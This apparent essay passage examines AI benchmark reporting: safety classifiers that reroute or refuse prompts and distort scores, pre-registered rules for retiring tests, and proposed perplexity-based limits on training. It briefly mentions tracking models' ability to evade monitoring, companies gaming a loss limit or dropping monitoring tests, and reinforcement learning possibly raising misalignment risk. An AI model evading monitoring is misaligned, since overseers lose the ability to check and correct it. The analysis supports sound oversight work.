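The settings may also be unpublished or unavailable. *Evaluation Cards* examined 180 pairings for which both a developer and an outsider had reported scores. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed for a rerun, such as the token limit, although the database may have missed some that appeared in footnotes. Even published settings may be unavailable on a newer model. For example, Opus 4.7 can't be run with the fixed thinking budget that Opus 4.6 used on MRCR.

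Safeguards can interfere with testing even when a model is on general release, as happened with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers checked every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. When an evaluator used Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, the older Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Evaluators who connected their own software to the model got a refusal instead, and could then send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure.

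How refusals were counted made a large difference on some tests. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18%, in second place, when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. When refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56%, in 94th place. Opus 4.8 had scored 93.6% in Anthropic's own test, so someone checking whether Fable 5 was worse at science than Opus 4.8 would find either almost no change or a drop of 38 points. Neither result shows how well Fable 5 would have answered the questions it refused. On Vals AI's overall index, the choice changed the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

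Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had taken over from Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, and published a score that combined both models' work. The organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 had refused about 35% of them. They also compared models on only the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without help, where it scored 22.8%, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. That's a fairer comparison of the models, but it leaves out many of the science tasks, so it can't show whether Fable 5 got worse at science.

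The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its official abstract reasoning test on Fable 5, because Anthropic's rule on keeping prompts would have meant handing over the foundation's private questions. Anyone who saw only a blank next to Fable 5 might wrongly suspect a bad result.

Testing the model without its safeguards would have avoided the refusals, but Anthropic did not release that version, Mythos 5, to the public. Anthropic could also adjust the classifiers at any time, so the same test might give a different result a month later. When *Claude's Benchmark Problems* appeared, Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5, so for a while outsiders couldn't test it at all. The article says these measures made it impossible to measure the model's abilities directly. That is true for biology and cybersecurity, where Vals AI met refusals almost every time, but it is too strong a claim for subjects in which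 the classifiers rarely blocked answers.

### What silence can't show

A missing score can't show whether performance declined, or by how much. If the chance of a regression is 60%, readers who treat every missing score as a regression will be wrong 40% of the time. Even at much lower odds, a customer might reasonably test the model before relying on it, since a test costs little compared with a failed product. Publicly accusing the developer requires much better evidence than deciding to run a test.

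Outsiders can't tell from a missing score what the developer knew. Suppose an outsider reruns the test and finds a drop of 15 points. The developer may have seen the same drop and hidden it, or it may have stopped running the test months earlier. A team may also have cut the row to save space without looking at the number. Only the first case involves concealment, but customers lose the same information in all three, and it's fair to ask the developer to publish the score.

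Even a pattern across many tests wouldn't prove intent. In the invented table, the developer omits half of its regressions and a tenth of its other results. Managers could be removing bad scores, or faulty tests could be more likely both to produce low scores and to be dropped. A researcher could check this using only tests that independent auditors had found sound. If the developer still omitted regressions far more often than other results, faulty tests would no longer be a good explanation.

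Establishing intent would require dated internal company records showing when staff first saw the score and when they decided to omit it. If the decision came first, the score can't have caused it. Anthropic could publish those two dates for Mythos Preview's missing MRCR score.

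## Rules for retiring a test that could be set in advance

Medical researchers use pre-registration, which means publishing a dated statement of which tests they will run and how they will report them before anyone knows the results. An AI developer could do the same and include the conditions under which it will stop using a test. It could still drop a bad benchmark, and readers could check, without seeing its internal records, whether it had followed a rule it chose before it knew which results the rule would remove.

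### A retirement procedure

Five steps would cover most cases. The exact thresholds matter less than the date on which the developer chooses them.

1. The developer publishes a dated list of tests before it has final scores for the new model. For each test, the list gives the version, the number of tasks, the metric, the settings and the earlier model to compare with. By default, every test in the last system card goes on the next list.
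2. The list says what would justify retiring a test. For example, the best models might score within five points of the practical maximum, an audit of randomly chosen tasks might find major faults in more than 10%, or scores might drop by more than five points when someone rewrites the questions. A published study might also show that another test predicts real work better. A low score for the new model is never a reason.
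3. Once a test meets one of these conditions, the developer reports it together with its replacement for at least one more release, for both the old and the new model. If the new model has regressed on the old test, the developer keeps reporting it until a later model recovers, or for two further releases.
4. The developer publishes a notice with the last score, its reasons and evidence, and advice on how to read earlier results.
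5. Someone outside the team that built the model makes the decision.

Developers test unfinished versions of a model throughout training, so they usually know something about its scores. Reusing the list of tests from the previous model's card mostly avoids this problem, because the developer sets that list when it releases the old model. If it adds a test later, it should disclose whether it has already run the test on early versions of the new model.

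A company that wants to keep an unreleased model secret can publish a hash of the list, which is a short string of characters that a program computes from the file. When the company later releases the list, anyone can recompute the string. It won't match if someone has changed even one word.

The condition on faulty tasks has to specify who audits the test and by what standard, as well as a percentage. By Wang and colleagues' count, a 10% limit would have retired SWE-Bench Pro (11.6% of tasks with major faults), Humanity's Last Exam (27%) and OpenAI's own GDPval (36%), but not SWE-bench Verified (4.2%). By OpenAI's count, the figure for Verified was 16.4%, so it would have been retired too. Results from small samples are also open to dispute. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen tasks are faulty, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

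The hardest part may be finding someone to decide whether a test should be retired. A benchmark's creator knows it best but may have a conflict of interest. OpenAI created MRCR and GraphWalks, which Anthropic used, so it would have been ruling on a competitor's choice of tests. OpenAI also created SWE-bench Verified, on which its own model trailed. Outside evaluators with inside access would be a better choice. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan for Anthropic to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. Approving changes to the list of benchmarks would add modestly to that job.

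### What the procedure would have changed for MRCR

Suppose Anthropic had adopted these rules when it published the Opus 4.6 card in February 2026, and had applied them to every model with a system card.

| Step | What the procedure would have required | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| List | MRCR at both lengths for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Reported it for Opus 4.7 only |
| Grounds | Evidence that GraphWalks predicts real long-context work better | Gave reasons but no figures |
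| Overlap | Both tests for Opus 4.7 and, because of the regression, for Opus 4.8 | Reported both for Opus 4.7 |
| Notice | A dated notice with the last scores | An employee replied to questions on X |
| Decision | Someone outside the model's team | Not stated |

MRCR would not have met any of the numerical conditions. Even Opus 4.6 scored more than five points below perfect, and Anthropic did not say that the tasks were faulty or that models had memorised them. The only remaining reason to retire it is Cherny's argument that GraphWalks better reflects how people use long texts. To retire it for that reason, Anthropic would have had to publish the internal results he mentioned, or a similar study.

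A rule requiring only one overlapping release would not have been enough to keep MRCR in the Opus 4.8 card. The Opus 4.7 card already included results on both tests for both models, so Anthropic could have followed that rule and still dropped MRCR. The extension for regressions would have required Anthropic to keep reporting it.

The list would also need a rule for settings that a new model doesn't support. Anthropic's usual MRCR scores for Opus 4.6, for example, relied on a fixed thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't have. The obvious rule is to rerun the old model with the closest setting that both models support, as Anthropic had already done with Opus 4.6.

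The procedure would have made four more scores public, for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 at two lengths each. They would have shown whether the poor results on MRCR persisted, but not why Opus 4.7 did badly or whether MRCR is a good test.

### Who can retire a benchmark for everyone

These rules would bind one developer, but San Joaquin and colleagues propose a three-phase process for retiring a benchmark for all its users. First, the benchmark's creators or an outside body regularly assess it against the grounds for retirement and decide whether to repair or withdraw it. They then write a report that gives the reasons, the evidence, a timetable, any alternatives and instructions for interpreting past results. Finally, they notify users, preferably where the benchmark first appeared, with a visible mark like the retraction notice on a scientific paper.

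An outside body can retire a test without its creators if they have lost their funding or don't reply. Because the body's motives may differ from the creators', San Joaquin and colleagues want it to accept appeals, with a contact person, a deadline and a review board of independent experts. Creators could respond to a full withdrawal by offering to repair part of the test.

A partly fictional sample notice, announced in May 2025 and effective that November, retires the original SWE-bench and advises users to switch to SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, OpenAI was telling people to stop using Verified as well. A notice that recommends a replacement should therefore state whether anyone has audited the replacement by the same standard.

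San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest that regulators or industry bodies could discourage the use of retired benchmarks by blocking access to models tested on them. This could punish a developer that kept publishing an unflattering old score so that customers could compare two models, but not one that had quietly dropped the test. A ban on using retired tests to advertise a model would do less harm.

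Fewer proposals ask for the retirement conditions to be set in advance. San Joaquin and colleagues advise creators to have a retirement plan when they launch a benchmark, but at minimum the plan need only cover archiving the data and code. They also cite *Audit Cards*, by Staufer and colleagues (2025), which comes closest to the second step above because it argues that evaluations should state what would make them out of date.

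### Labelling a test instead of deleting it

A developer or evaluator can warn readers about a test without removing it. Epoch AI has marked SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", but still explains the method and presents results on the benchmark's page. It also records in a dated changelog whether each change should affect scores.

Labelling a criticised test's scores, rather than deleting them, lets readers keep comparing old and new models. It also preserves the evidence for anyone who disputes the criticism or wants to rescore the results after someone repairs the test. If a developer deletes the scores, others will find it very hard to overturn its judgement of the test.

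One drawback of labels is that people copy numbers into other tables without the warning. A one-word label also doesn't show whether the fault affects 5% of the tasks or half of them, or whether a two-point lead is still meaningful. A useful label would link to a list of the faulty tasks and include a date, so that readers could tell whether the warning came before or after a particular score.

Preserving old results also costs much less than producing new ones. If Epoch AI stopped testing new models on Verified, the existing scores would still be useful, but they wouldn't show whether next year's model had regressed. The archive of a retired test needs only a label, while during the overlap the developer also has to keep running the test.

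### What pre-registration did in medicine

Medicine has had rules like these for years. A clinical trial measures several outcomes, such as deaths or blood pressure, and researchers who choose which to report after seeing the data can make a useless treatment look effective. Many countries therefore require researchers to register a trial's outcomes before it starts.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of trial reporting guidelines that allows researchers to change their outcomes after a trial begins if they declare and explain the changes. For each of the 67 trials, one researcher compared the published outcomes with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial. A second checked the work, and a senior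 colleague repeated it. If the team found undeclared changes, it sent the journal a letter for publication.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
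| All | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

The trials had registered 97 primary outcomes, the ones a trial mainly exists to measure, and 13 trials left out at least one entirely. Secondary outcomes were reported worse, and only 55% of the 818 were reported correctly. Researchers also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, an average of more than five per trial. The figures for individual journals are rough because they can rest on very few outcomes, such as the *BMJ*'s 25%, which is one outcome out of four.

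The journals' responses were mixed. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, but took an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* published its two as online comments and formally corrected one trial. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter. Both said they lacked the space to report every outcome, although both had published trials that reported new outcomes without declaring them. The *New England Journal* added that interested readers could compare a paper with its registration themselves, which had taken the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", but CONSORT lets researchers depart from the plan as long as they say so.

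Registration clearly did not stop researchers from switching outcomes, but it gave a small team the dated record they needed to prove the switching. COMPare could not measure how much switching registration prevents because it had no unregistered trials for comparison. The team also counted every undeclared change, whether or not it made the treatment look better. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review that included eight studies of this question, in which switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

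One trial in the COMPare project had three different sets of outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period, so nobody could say which set the researchers should have followed. A developer should keep its list of tests in one place. The COMPare team also departed from its own plan by adding two outcomes at the end of the study, and declared them. It publicly corrected the two errors it knew of among the 756 discrepancies it had reported. A developer could likewise declare changes to its list and publicly correct known errors.

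### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

An AI developer can run a benchmark every week during training and change the model in response, whereas researchers in a properly blinded trial don't learn the result until the end. Even a list of benchmarks published months before launch may therefore reflect early scores, which is the main reason to carry tests over from one model to the next by default.

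Trial outcomes also stay useful for longer than benchmarks. Death remains worth measuring however good the drugs become, and patients can't improve their results by memorising answers, as models can. A benchmark registry would therefore need an orderly way to remove tests, which medicine hardly needs.

Medical trials face more outside checks than AI evaluations do. A journal editor can refuse a paper, and the law in many places requires trials to be registered, whereas a developer publishes its own system card without an outside editor. COMPare suggests that editors are a weaker safeguard than they seem, but the journals had at least made a public commitment that outsiders could hold them to.

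A wrong or missing benchmark score can often be corrected much faster than a wrong or missing trial result. Repeating a trial takes years and new patients, whereas an outsider can often rerun a public benchmark in days, as long as both models are still available. A developer's list would also help with this, because outsiders could look up exactly which settings to use.

### What European and Californian law require

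The main European and Californian rules require developers to report some evaluations, but neither requires the same test from one release to the next.

The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to run state-of-the-art evaluations of systemic risks and to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including results, by the time they put it on the market. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Signatories must record how and why they change their overall safety framework, but they do not have to explain why they drop a benchmark. The requirement for state-of-the-art tests may even encourage them to replace old ones.

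In one situation, the code does give companies a reason to keep using the same benchmarks. A company can do less work on a new model if it shows that the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. To show this, it has to compare the two models' scores on relevant benchmarks.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of those risks, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So it would have to explain dropping a test only if the test was part of the framework and the change was material. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Leaving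 out a single score probably wouldn't break that rule, though an extremely selective summary might.

Both sets of rules concern severe risks, so they would not normally cover tests such as MRCR. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the AI Office keep a list of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, beginning with areas such as biological weapons, and that companies selling models in the EU be required to update their model cards after each retirement notice. This would deal with faulty tests that stay in use. To catch sound tests that developers drop, the AI Office could make the simpler request that each model report include a table of every test from the last report, with the new score or a reason for its absence.

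### Objections to a fixed list

A developer that commits to publishing its scores on certain tests has more reason to train its model to do well on them, because it can be sure the scores will appear. A public list of the tests gives the developer no new information, since it chooses them itself. Fresh or private tasks are the best protection against such training. If a model improves by ten points on the listed test and by two on new tasks of the same kind, readers can see that most of the improvement didn't carry over to the new tasks.

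Extra tests often cost little to run. San Joaquin and colleagues note that users can run a replacement benchmark on existing models straight away, without new training. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, reading 100 problems of a million tokens each would cost about $500 per model. Tests that need human graders or days of agent work cost far more, so the developer could run a random sample of those during the overlap. With 100 pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 7 points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a fall as large as the one on MRCR, but it would miss a fall of three points.

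Models outgrow tests, and keeping every benchmark forever would soon fill system cards with useless numbers. The history of MMLU suggests that retirement conditions set in advance could prevent this. The newsletter Understanding AI gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, and puts the practical maximum at about 93% because some questions contain errors. A rule that allowed retirement within five points of that maximum would have applied from GPT-4o onwards. GPT-4.1 could then have served as the overlap, and OpenAI could have dropped MMLU in 2025. Companies stopped reporting it at about that time anyway, so the rule would have required almost nothing of them beyond a short notice.

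Some safety tests have to stay secret, but the developer can still name each one, give its number of tasks and a hash of its files, and report the score. An outside inspector could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had swapped the tasks. The retirement condition also needs to change for tests of dangerous skills, so that the developer keeps reporting a saturated test until it has a harder one.

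### When a limit depends on the score

So far, a poor score has done some harm to a developer's reputation and perhaps lost it some customers. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure, perplexity, that could determine whether a company may train a stronger model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

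Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a text the model has not seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 is on average about as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss, since e^0.69 is roughly 2.

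*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities as models enter a window of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. This is much like pre-registration, because everyone would know the measure and the condition before the models existed.

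Small changes in the measure would have large consequences. OpenAI calculated log-perplexity for 13 models on its own unpublished code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates from these figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A company would cross the whole 0.02-wide window in about seven weeks at the faster rate, compared with 11 months at the slower one.

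The choice of tokenizer alone could change a model's log-perplexity by much more than that. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,350, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.74. A limit of 0.75 would stop the second model and allow the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference.

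Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but described three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. The main one is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

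This is a strong objection, and OpenAI's own data support it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. Pachocki had already named advances outside pretraining as a weakness of the proposal, so the two companies disagree more about how useful a single number can be than about the facts. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

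Kaplan's other two objections are that companies could respond to a limit by worsening the loss figure without weakening the model, which would be very easy, or by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of cheating. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but probably not every subtler version, such as training data that makes the figure worse in ways that are hard to undo. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as a first step, if a reasonable third party enforces it.

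Nobody yet has the job of checking that developers follow rules for retiring a test. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed perplexity as a shared measure in a post on limits for superintelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

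Anthropic has a stake in this argument, since a careless per-token limit would constrain it sooner than OpenAI. But Kaplan raised these objections before any limit existed and published Anthropic's figures with them.

Such a limit would need a rule for retiring both the loss measure and the monitoring tests. A company close to the threshold would have a reason to find fault with the loss measure, to change the dataset or tokenizer, or to drop any monitoring test that showed it had not reached the milestone. OpenAI dropped two of its own monitoring tests in 2026 after a poor result, and at the time the decision affected only what it reported. If the right to train its next model had depended on those scores, the company could have removed the obstacle by withdrawing the tests. Companies that agree on a limit would therefore need to fix the dataset, the unit and the monitoring tests together,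 and have an outside body approve any change.
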